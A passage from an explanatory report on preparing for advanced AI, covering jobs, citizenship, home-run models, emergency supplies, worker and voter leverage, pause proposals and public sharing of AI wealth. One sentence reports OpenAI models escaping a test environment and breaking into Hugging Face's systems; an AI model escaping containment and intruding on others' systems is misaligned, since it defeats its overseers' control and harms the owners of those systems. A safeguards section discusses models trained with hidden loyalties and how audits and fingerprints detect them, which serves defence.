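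The American and French studies both find that companies adjust mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. An employee in an exposed occupation is therefore safer than an applicant, and has reason to be cautious about resigning before finding another job. Applicants for junior posts also compete with experienced workers. In May 2026, people with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of applications for entry-level jobs on Indeed, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

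The wider labour market is weak but not collapsing. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, while unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0% over the year while inflation was near 4%, so real pay fell on this measure. High inflation explains the fall in real pay at least as well as AI does.

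### Whether to join a frontier developer

Frontier developers pay extremely well, and their staff may receive shares before the public can buy them. 80,000 Hours adds that as AI becomes more useful, a 1% gain in its efficiency is worth more, which raises the value of the engineering that only people can do. Employees may also see what unreleased models can do months before outsiders, and can object from inside if managers take risks.

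But few people have the skills for these jobs. AI already does much of the engineering, so the jobs could disappear early, and employees' shares could fall at the same time. There is also a moral objection. 80,000 Hours warns that frontier work may speed up AI without helping society adapt, and recommends using the same skills for safety research or for applying existing AI to social problems.

Many people who would have to start from nothing don't have time to qualify for a job at a frontier developer. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* describes three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Someone who begins a three-year degree in 2027 would graduate after AGI in the first scenario and have a whole career ahead in the last. Todd argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior official have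 very different influence now. A job at a frontier developer is a strong hedge for the few who can get one soon, but the hope of getting one is a poor reason for everyone else to abandon a trade.

### Why the country may matter more

Poor countries have often caught up with rich ones by offering cheap labour. Suppose a batch of shirts takes 100 hours to sew. If wages are $1 an hour in one country and $20 in another, a company saves $1,900 a batch, before shipping costs, by building its factory in the poorer one. If a robot can do the work for 20 cents an hour anywhere, the saving disappears. The company then cares more about cheap electricity, safe property and nearness to customers. The poorer country loses the wages, and with them the savings and experience it would have used to build its own industries.

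This is why Trammell and Patel expect catch-up growth to end under full automation. Some poor countries have sunny land or minerals that robot factories would need, but the income would go to landowners and governments, and politics would determine whether anyone else got a share. People there might still live better than they do now, with cheap medical advice and teaching from AI, while falling further behind rich countries.

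Nationality also matters because governments would probably make public payments to their own citizens first. A commenter on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* argued that people outside the United States need savings more, because their governments have no major AI companies to tax. The commenter overlooked China, which has such companies, and countries such as Norway, whose public funds can own shares in foreign ones. But the worry is serious for citizens of countries with neither major AI companies nor such a fund.

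Todd recommends becoming a citizen of a country likely to control AI wealth, such as the United States or a close ally. He told the Future of Life Institute that American taxes take about 30% of national income and that much of the money goes to welfare programmes, so redistribution would be large even if nothing changed. He also expects voters to insist on more if their wages fall while a few people become trillionaires. But an authoritarian government could ignore voters, and moving to that country would then have been a mistake.

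Few people can act on this advice in time. Todd guessed that someone entering the United States on a work visa could apply for citizenship after five to seven years. American law generally requires five years as a permanent resident first, or three for someone married to a citizen, and getting permanent residence can take years. A work visa also depends on having a job, which AI may take away. Moving can separate a family from grandparents and friends. Todd has not moved. He said he was too lazy and the sacrifice was too great, though he wondered whether he might regret it.

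People who qualify for a second nationality through a parent or spouse may get the right to live in another country for the price of some documents and fees, without having to move there. That right could also help them leave if a small group took political control at home, provided the border was still open.

### One's own model or a company's agent

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by answering email or booking a train. If a company runs it, the user gets a strong model and needs no special hardware. But the company can raise the price, change the rules or withdraw the service, and it sees whatever the agent handles. Governments can also interrupt access, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

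The alternative is to download an open-weight model and run it at home. Nobody can then withdraw it, and private papers need not leave the house. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and for reasonable speed a computer has to hold them all in memory. The space they need is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. The computer also needs a few spare gigabytes of memory for the conversation and its other programs.

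| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Typical machine for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A desktop with a large graphics card |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | An expensive workstation |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server, or several machines together |

Buying hardware to run AI at home seldom saves money. If a suitable desktop costs $3,000 and lasts four years, it costs $62.50 a month. Using it four hours a day at 300 watts adds about $6.50 if electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, which brings the total to about $69 a month. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, $69 would buy 3.6 million tokens of input and a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words of answers. An agent that works all day could use more than that, so a heavy user might save by owning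 the machine. Most households would pay the same or more for a weaker model.

The gap in ability is also wider on a home computer than the rankings imply. The best open-weight models trail the best public ones by about three months, but the largest need far more memory than a household computer has. A smaller model may summarise a letter well but fail at a long dispute with an insurer. The most useful test is to try the local model on the ten tasks the household would most need done.

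Running a model at home does not replace lost wages or stop an employer, a bank or a government from using a stronger one. The owner also has no practical way to tell whether the developer trained the model to favour someone. A local agent that logs in to a bank or email account still leaves records there. For most people, the sensible compromise is to use a company's agent for hard tasks and keep a small model on a computer they already own, for private documents and for days when the company's service is down. Buying a workstation makes more sense for people whose work would stop without AI.

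### Data, supplies and people

The cheapest preparations are for sudden emergencies, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack on the power supply. In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, Norman (2026) thinks household preparation is worthwhile for what he calls "messy middle" scenarios, where things go badly wrong but small measures still help. He suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on it, then turning to prevention.

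One of Norman's suggestions is a reusable respirator, which costs roughly £20 to £40 with filters. His choice of model follows that of Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens. The respirator has to fit, so family members may need different sizes, and a beard can break the seal. Shops could sell out within days of an outbreak, so it is worth buying one early.

To protect against cyberattacks, Norman recommends a password manager, a different password for every account, two-factor authentication and automatic updates. He also wants families to agree on a way to check urgent requests. For example, a father who gets a call in his daughter's voice begging for money would hang up and call her usual number. This costs nothing and is already useful because AI can now imitate voices.

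Norman and John-Clark Levin, who wrote *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, both advise keeping irreplaceable files on an offline drive. An attack on a cloud service could otherwise destroy the only copies of a family's photographs. A second drive in another building also protects against fire.

Torres's *Practical Preparedness Checklist (3–7 Days)* (2026) recommends storing food and water for three to seven days, and keeping cash in small notes in case cards stop working. Norman prefers supplies for one or two weeks and adds medicine and batteries. At a gallon of drinking water per person per day, a family of four needs 12 gallons for three days. A two-week supply is 56 gallons and weighs over 200 kilograms. A small flat may only have room for the shorter supply.

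*Do you want a first-principled preparedness guide* compares measures by how much danger each removes for its price. Stored food and blankets did little for the victims of Hurricane Katrina, most of whom died from drowning or injuries. By this standard, a bunker is expensive for the little protection it gives, and a household gains more from its own supply of clean water than from its own electricity.

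Privacy is harder to secure. Levin expects AI to search old recordings that nobody has time to examine today, and to recognise people by their faces or even the veins under their skin. Covering one's face would therefore not guarantee anonymity. People can share less from now on, but they can't erase what cameras have already recorded. Someone who is so careful that they stay away from a lawful protest for fear of future surveillance also gives up influence while it still counts.

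Trusted people are useful in more scenarios than anything a household can store. Todd advises knowing someone who follows AI closely and can say whether a new model matters. He also recommends choosing a few good sources and reading them at set times. He told the Future of Life Institute that during the war in Ukraine he watched forecasts of the chance of a nuclear attack on London. Only a sharp rise would have made him leave, so he could ignore most of the news. Levin values friendships for their own sake, and expects jobs that depend on being liked and trusted to be the last automated.

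### Where the lists contradict each other

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to save or spend. Todd wants people to save, while Levin tells them to take the family trip to Italy now. Norman recommends Todd's guide, but the Italy trip is also among the items on Levin's list that he agrees with most. Denkenberger found the same split over pensions, with some people advising no retirement saving at all and others advising more than usual. Todd told his interviewer that, in a standard model of saving, even a fairly large chance of money becoming useless would justify spending only 1 or 2% more than normal. A family with a few years' expenses saved can afford the Italy trip, though one with only a month's saved probably can't.

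They also disagree about children. Levin advises against rushing, because he expects fertility medicine in the 2030s to make pregnancy in one's forties about as routine as it is in one's thirties today. Todd finds waiting tempting for people who would be equally happy to start a family now or in five years. Norman disagrees with Levin on this more than on anything else and thinks having children is probably good despite the risks. Levin's advice is poor for anyone who already knows they want children, because it depends on a medical forecast, and a couple who wait for a treatment that comes too late can't get their fertile years back.

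Some items on Todd's list also conflict. A home outside the city may be safer in a pandemic or a war, but it's easier to advance a career and build a network of well-informed people in a city. Someone who can work remotely might manage all three. For most others, relying on a friend with a spare room in the country is cheaper than moving there.

### What to do first

The table lists the cheapest steps first and gives a rough judgement of how many of five outcomes each would help in: slow change, falling wages, an AI monopoly, political control by a small group, and sudden disruption. None of the steps would help a household much if AI killed everyone or made everyone rich.

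| Step | Cost | Outcomes in which it helps | Sign that it has become useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure accounts and a family check | A few hours | 4: all except political control | Relatives forget the check or stop using it |
| Friends, family and neighbours | Time | 5: all | Nobody could ask anybody else for a bed for a week |
| Offline copies | An afternoon and a drive or two | 3: slow change, monopoly, disruption | The drive fails or no program can open the files |
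| Respirator | £20 to £40 each | 1: disruption | It no longer seals, or the filters are too old |
| Food, water and medicine | Up to a few hundred pounds | 2: slow change, disruption | Supplies pass their dates |
| Sharing less personal data | Some convenience | 2: monopoly, political control | Cameras and phone companies record the same things anyway |
| Learning to direct AI at work | Months of practice | 3: slow change, falling wages, monopoly | AI plans and checks the work without help |
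| A model at home | Nothing on an existing computer, otherwise thousands | 3: monopoly, political control, disruption | It fails at the tasks the household needs |
| Second citizenship | Fees, and often many years | 2: falling wages, political control | New citizens can't claim payments, or the border closes |
| Job at a frontier developer | Often years of training | 2: falling wages, monopoly | The company stops hiring people for that work |
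| Moving out of the city | A new home and perhaps a new job | 1: disruption | The family can't reach work or a doctor |

The number of outcomes in which a step helps doesn't show how much it helps in each. A second citizenship helps in only two, but in one of them it could decide whether a family has any income. A household might reasonably do the easy steps in a fortnight, then put its remaining effort into one harder step that suits it, such as claiming a nationality through a grandparent or learning a skill an employer will pay for.

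According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab will update the paper's main results every month, which gives workers a public warning sign. If the employment shortfall spreads from people in their early twenties to experienced workers, seniority no longer offers much protection. If companies begin to dismiss staff rather than just hire fewer, employees in occupations exposed to AI can no longer rely on keeping their jobs and should start looking for other work before their colleagues do.

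## Using collective leverage while it lasts

Employees who act together while their employer still needs them might improve the terms for everyone, whereas leaving an exposed job before colleagues do protects only one household. Voters and taxpayers might also improve the terms by acting together.

People who can still withhold work, skills, taxes or votes should use that leverage to secure lasting guarantees before AI makes their cooperation unnecessary. 80,000 Hours warns that people living under an AI-powered regime might have even less power to overturn it than disenfranchised groups had in the past.

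These forms of leverage would probably run out at different times. AI researchers could lose theirs early, because their own employers are trying to automate research. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Taxpayers lose influence once AI companies supply most of the state's revenue. Votes could remain effective longest, provided people still count them and the police and courts still enforce the result.

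A strike can remain powerful even after most of the work is automated. If machines do 90% of the work in a port and crane operators do the rest, the operators can still stop every ship. But a small group is easier to replace. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept much of the traffic flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who stayed at work.

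### Whether people without economic weight can keep their rights

There are encouraging cases besides the pensioners whom rich democracies support. In April 1977, disabled protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the US government signed rules against disability discrimination in programmes it funded. Employers had shut many of them out of paid work, so a strike was no use to them. But the Black Panthers brought them meals, the mayor took their side, and the police would have looked terrible if they had dragged people out of their wheelchairs.

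The Cherokee had the opposite experience. In a 1791 treaty, the United States guaranteed them their remaining land, when it had good reason to want peace with them. By the 1830s it no longer needed their friendship, and settlers wanted the land. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory, but neither the state nor the president followed its reasoning. In 1838 soldiers drove the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

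People without economic power can therefore win rights if others who have it take their side, but this helps little if hardly anyone has it. An early guarantee is not enough either, because the Cherokee had one and nobody with independent power would enforce it. The best use of present leverage may be to obtain things that provide more leverage later, such as a legal veto, assets held directly by the public, or human officers in the military chain of command. A promise of future payments is worth less, since a government that no longer needs its citizens can break it.

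### What AI company staff can do

Employees of frontier developers can do real damage by leaving, because competitors would hire them at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within a week. But they used their power to restore a chief executive, and many held stakes that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

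Staff have also won limits on what their employers sell, but these limits don't always last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure to loosen limits on military use, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused.

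The largest joint action so far is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. It warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the staff wanted neutral rules binding every company at once and a way to verify compliance.

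The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

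The statement shows how far the concern reaches inside the companies, but it's weak evidence of staff leverage. No signatory threatened to stop work. OpenAI's employees weren't confronting their employer, since the company endorsed the effort in its own statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The Decoder notes that the signatories disagree with one another. Their disagreement is easier to overlook in a request for tools than in a demand for a particular limit.

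More calls for restraint followed, but Congress passed no law. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities, and Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, though Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Nobody can tell how much of this the employees caused, since Amodei gave the speed of AI progress since the summer as a reason for changing his mind.

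A narrower demand might achieve more. Forethought recommends that separate teams of people control different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all of it, and that several people review the code. A developer that adopted these rules would still need many employees to cooperate, and they could refuse if an executive tried to misuse the system.

### Bargaining over data

Journalists, scientists and artists can withhold new information, but they currently earn little from it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever can gather and process it on the largest scale. Ordinary users also give data away in billions of small transactions, where one person's refusal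 makes no difference.

Suppose an AI developer would pay up to $100 million a year for the articles of a thousand local newspapers. Their coverage overlaps, so losing any one paper would cost the developer only $10,000, and a paper bargaining alone can't get more than that. If all thousand refuse together, the developer would lose the full $100 million, so the papers can ask for up to $100,000 each.

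Vincent and colleagues propose that groups like this pool their rights and appoint a trusted intermediary to negotiate for them. The members first have to stop developers from taking the articles without permission, for example by scraping their websites, or there is nothing to negotiate. The intermediary can then bargain over payment, how developers use the information, and what they must report. A group of hospitals could license its records for drug research and forbid their use in surveillance. The intermediary could also keep some material private for testing, because auditors need information that a model wasn't trained on.

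Competition law is a serious obstacle, since a thousand newspapers agreeing on terms may look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators for a "safe harbour", a rule confirming that such ventures are legal. They acknowledge that organised labour could become a harmful cartel too. Researchers would also need better ways to estimate how much a set of data improves a model. The group could also break up, because once 999 newspapers are refusing, the developer might offer the last one far more than $100,000 for the stories it shares with the others.

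Vincent and colleagues argue against relying on regulation or open models instead, since AI companies have the political influence to weaken regulation, and profiting from an open model still takes capital. Their own proposal is limited because developers already have most older public text and can train AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. People who discover new facts therefore have more bargaining power than people whose past work is already online. A contract would also do little to restrain a government willing to take the data by force.

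### Safeguards that voters could demand

Voters can ask for protections that no group of employees could impose on every company. Some American states have begun to require transparency, and Amodei names laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state laws also urged the developers to slow down together.

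Forethought wants developers to disclose what their AI models can do (including models used only internally), who uses them, and how much computing power each use takes. If publishing this information would be dangerous, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties should see it instead. Employees who report wrongdoing would need secure channels and protection from retaliation. Forethought also proposes that government AI should never serve a political party's interests and that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup.

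The main safeguards restrain different people, and each has a weak point:

| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| AI trained to obey the law | Officials and executives who give illegal orders | The developer, by retraining it, or a legislature that changes the law |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Company leaders, rogue employees and foreign agents | The company, by refusing access, unless the law requires it |
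| Strong AI shared among several institutions | Anyone who would otherwise have it alone | The developer, or a government that controls who may use it |
| Military AI from several suppliers | The leaders of any one supplier | Defence officials, by excluding the other suppliers |
| Command divided among several officers | Heads of state and generals | A head of state, if courts and legislators allow it |
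| Whistleblower protection | Anyone who relies on secrecy | A legislature, or a company that replaces the staff who could report |

Training AI to obey the law would leave gaps, because some steps towards a coup may be legal. Forethought points out that secretly making an AI system loyal to one person might not break any law, so developers would need to give AI a separate rule against helping with it.

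Auditors looking for hidden loyalties need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. Developers can also take a fingerprint of a finished model, which is a short string calculated from all its parameters. If anyone alters a parameter, the model's fingerprint will no longer match the copies of the original fingerprint stored elsewhere. This reveals tampering but not a loyalty trained into the model before the fingerprint was taken, so it can't replace an audit.

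Buying robots from three manufacturers adds little protection if all three use the same developer's AI to design or run them. How widely an AI capability is shared should also depend on the capability. Forethought would make help with planning and strategy widely available, but give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems, and have several government bodies oversee weapons research.

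A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, partly because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. It also argues that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms without the supplier's agreement. But the dispute over Claude showed that a government can exclude the supplier instead. Contract limits would be much stronger if every major supplier insisted on them or a law required them.

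### Pausing or banning the strongest AI

A pause would address the timing problem by keeping people necessary for longer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates.

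In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill's official summary, by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out four main measures:

- A permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
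- A pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has safety rules and a review process in place.
- Up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.
- A US policy of seeking agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The first part of the definition comes close to AGI, so the ban would cover much of what frontier developers are trying to build. If the ban worked, no company or president could gain sole control of such a system. But the agency would supervise every frontier model and the destruction of any superintelligence, so whoever controlled the agency would have great power over the industry. A secret government project could also be harder to check once companies had stopped competing with it. The bill would therefore need strong oversight by courts and legislators to reduce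 the concentration of power rather than shift it to the government.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the companies. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, and the government could block training or release.

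David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small, specialised models can't. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, but two and a half times the revenue of a start-up with $20 million.

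An exemption for models well behind the frontier would answer much of this objection. It would not help a newcomer that faced the full cost just as it was about to catch up, though shared testing centres or public funding might. Safety advocates also worry that exemptions could cover small models that anyone can download and modify.

Limits on capability affect competition differently from fixed costs. If a law barred every company from exceeding today's best model, followers would catch up with the leader, so competition at that level could increase. A waiting period would also slow the loop in which a leader's AI builds better AI, which is the most likely route to a lasting monopoly. But the wait has to apply to every company, because one that waits alone may lose the lead to a less cautious competitor.

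Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days in total, compared with about 18 months for six 90-day waits.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and for an international agreement to slow down, because making superintelligence safe could take many years and America's lead over China is much shorter. If China refused, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The plan aims mainly to keep AI under human control, but an agreement that both countries could verify would also make it harder for either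 to gain a monopoly.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the simpler objection that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public, so Anthropic's support doesn't prove that the rule is a trick. But its interest in the rule is a reason to let people with no stake in the company decide where the thresholds go and who enforces them.

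The Sanders bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 (Parekh (2026), *AI: Pacing 2.0*), which improves the chances of some regulation. But President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto a bill. Sacks told CBS News in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

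### How these efforts could backfire

80,000 Hours advises most people to keep power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly, because direct work carries several dangers. Warnings about takeovers can start a scramble for power. Detailed accounts of how a small group might succeed could give somebody ideas, and campaigns can provoke opposition from people who expect to gain.

A successful campaign may also just move the danger from companies to officials. For example, voters frightened of AI companies might give a president the power to inspect every model and stop any release. Such a law would be safer if inspectors also reported to the legislature and companies could challenge orders in court.

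80,000 Hours suggests choosing measures that an ambitious person would find hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits, over detailed plans of attack. It prefers the phrase "power concentration" to the more hostile "power grabs". It advises people who doubt their own judgement on the subject, and have nobody to correct it, to work on something else, but thinks this work is probably the best option for those who are well placed to help.

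This advice doesn't fit easily with the timing argument, since people who wait for a safer plan may lose the leverage to carry it out. The conflict is smaller for ordinary political activity than for a career, because a voter who asks a candidate to protect whistleblowers isn't giving anyone a plan for a coup. Spreading the idea is also less of a worry now that more than a thousand AI employees have called for ways to slow the technology and a senator is campaigning against "AI oligarchs". Power could still move to the wrong people, so before supporting any new control over AI, it is worth asking who could stop the person in charge of it.

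## Choosing how the public could share in AI wealth

Any scheme for sharing AI wealth puts somebody in charge of the money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give ordinary people over the capital that produces the income. With philanthropy, people have no control and depend on gifts. Universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, gives them control only through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund gives them slightly more, because the state owns shares on their behalf and can vote at company meetings. Under universal basic capital (UBC), each person owns income-earning assets. In the proposal that gives people the most control, they would also hold a device that could shut down some of the machines.

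The public could also share in AI wealth through universal basic services, which would provide everyone with necessities such as housing, food and health care instead of cash. Another proposal is a windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who could stop it | What people would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners, out of their wealth | Any donor | Nothing |
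| Windfall clause | A company, out of very large profits | The owners, by moving profits or changing the terms | A legal claim, if the contract gives them one |
| UBI | Taxpayers | A government or legislature | Their votes |
| Basic services | Taxpayers or a public fund | A government or legislature | Their votes, and the homes and clinics already built |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Companies, through dividends and rising share prices | A government, by cutting the payout or spending the fund | Their votes, and whatever remains in the fund |
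| UBC | Companies, in the same way | A government that seizes the shares, or a board that pays no dividends | Their shares, unless the state took them |
| UBC with switches | Companies, in the same way | Anyone who can disable the switches | The power to stop machines until then |

### Gifts and promises

Scott Alexander's case for relaxing about inequality depends on charity from enormous fortunes. According to Laine, American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before 1% of it could give everyone on Earth $500,000. That implies they own about $6 trillion now, and 1% of that is about $7.50 per person.

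Sixteen doublings would take about 227 years at 5% annual growth, 42 years at 30%, and four years if wealth doubled every three months. Most of the money would also arrive near the end. After eight doublings, 1% would provide only about $2,000 each. Charity on this scale might eventually make everyone comfortable, but it would do little for a family whose wages stopped in the early years.

Even very large pledges become small when divided among everyone. If Anthropic's co-founders together owned 10% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, the 80% of their equity that they have pledged would come to $120 billion, or $15 for each person in the world. Donors also choose their causes, and they might reasonably spend the money on vaccines or AI safety research, in which case an unemployed plumber in Ohio would receive none of it.

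Trammell and Ho describe how giving by robot owners could become dependable. If the owners needed one another's cooperation, and each refused to deal with anyone who didn't pay a yearly share to the public, every owner would pay. But a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the arrangement, and people without capital would have no part in the negotiations. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

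A windfall clause is meant to bind AI companies to share very large profits, and they sign it before anyone knows which of them will earn such profits. Suppose a developer signs a contract to give away half of any annual profit above 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion. Signing costs almost nothing now, because no company earns that much. If the developer later makes $3 trillion in a year, it owes $1 trillion, or $125 for each of eight billion people. It could avoid paying by moving profits to a company that never signed, or by spending so much on new data centres that it reports little profit. A court would also have to enforce the contract against what might by then be the most powerful company in the world.

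OpenAI has already changed a promise of this kind. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the cap, and the non-profit received an ordinary stake of about 26%. The non-profit gained something valuable immediately, but it gave up its claim to nearly all of the profit if profits became extreme, which is the situation windfall clauses are meant for.

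### Cash and services from the state

A universal basic income of $12,000 a year for each of 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion, roughly an eighth of the country's current output. The government would have to raise that money every year, and a later government could reduce the payment or let inflation erode it.

Whether this makes UBI unsafe depends on why states look after people. If they do so mainly because they need workers, the payments could shrink once workers are no longer needed. Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic, because pensioners already receive so much support. Rich citizens also pay taxes partly because other rich citizens would pursue anyone who cheated, and that could continue even when workers are no longer needed. Trammell and Ho still understand why people would want a stronger guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy.

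Basic services protect people from rising prices. If rents double, a monthly cheque covers half as much of the rent, but a family in a free public flat still has the flat. The family has less choice about where and how to live, though, and officials could let the service deteriorate without voting to cut it. Universal services would go well beyond today's welfare states, because even Norway and Sweden don't provide everyone with food and housing.

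Trials suggest that cash payments do not make most people stop working. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite research that generally finds only small reductions in work, along with better well-being and a greater sense of security. The experiments they cite include one in Finland that paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, and one in Germany that paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years.

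These results are useful for the transition, when a government might worry that payments would discourage people from taking the jobs that remain. They are much weaker evidence about a world without wages. Participants knew the money would end, so they had good reason to keep their jobs. The groups were too small to affect rents or require new taxes. Above all, a trial can't show whether a government would keep paying for fifty years after it stopped needing its citizens' work. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has yet adopted a permanent UBI.

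### What Alaska and Norway have done with their funds

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and the amount varies a lot. The Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend* reports that the payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. It was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists $1,200 for 2026, including $200 towards energy bills.

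The fund could support much larger payments. Fortune (2025) valued it at $83 billion, or about $138,000 for each of some 600,000 recipients. By law the state can draw 5% of the fund's average value over five years annually, which would come to nearly $7,000 per recipient. Most of the draw now pays for government. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), it supplies more than 60% of the state's unrestricted revenue, more than oil and gas do.

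The dividend and public services therefore compete for the same money. Since 2017, legislators have set the dividend in budget negotiations (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024). In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900, but the legislature approved $1,000, the smallest in the state's history after inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that cutting the dividend to pay for government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. A $1,000 cut is 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income.

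Alaska offers mixed evidence about public funds. Its fund has lasted fifty years, through many changes of government, and still pays everyone equally. But legislators found it easy to shrink the payment, even though every voter receives one.

Norway's fund is far larger per citizen. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026) puts it at 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June, or about four million kroner (more than $400,000) for each of 5.6 million Norwegians. The government's guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or about $12,000 per person, through the ordinary budget rather than on cheques to citizens, so Trammell and Ho consider this arrangement closer to basic services.

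The fund also gives Norwegians a share of AI profits made abroad. Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026) reports that the fund owns on average 1.5% of every listed company in the world, and that its stake in the chip maker Nvidia is worth $62 billion. That is about $11,000 for each Norwegian, and it comes from a company their government could not tax directly. Other countries without major AI companies could copy this, but they would need money to invest, which Norway got from decades of oil revenue.

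Owning shares has given Norway a small say in how companies are run. Its fund voted on 76,000 proposals at 7,000 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026. Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) warns that shareholders' rights are weakening around the world, leaving them with fewer votes and less chance to hold boards to account. At a company like Anthropic, whose founders keep a majority of the vote on most matters, the fund could collect dividends but would have very little influence.

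### Shares in people's own names

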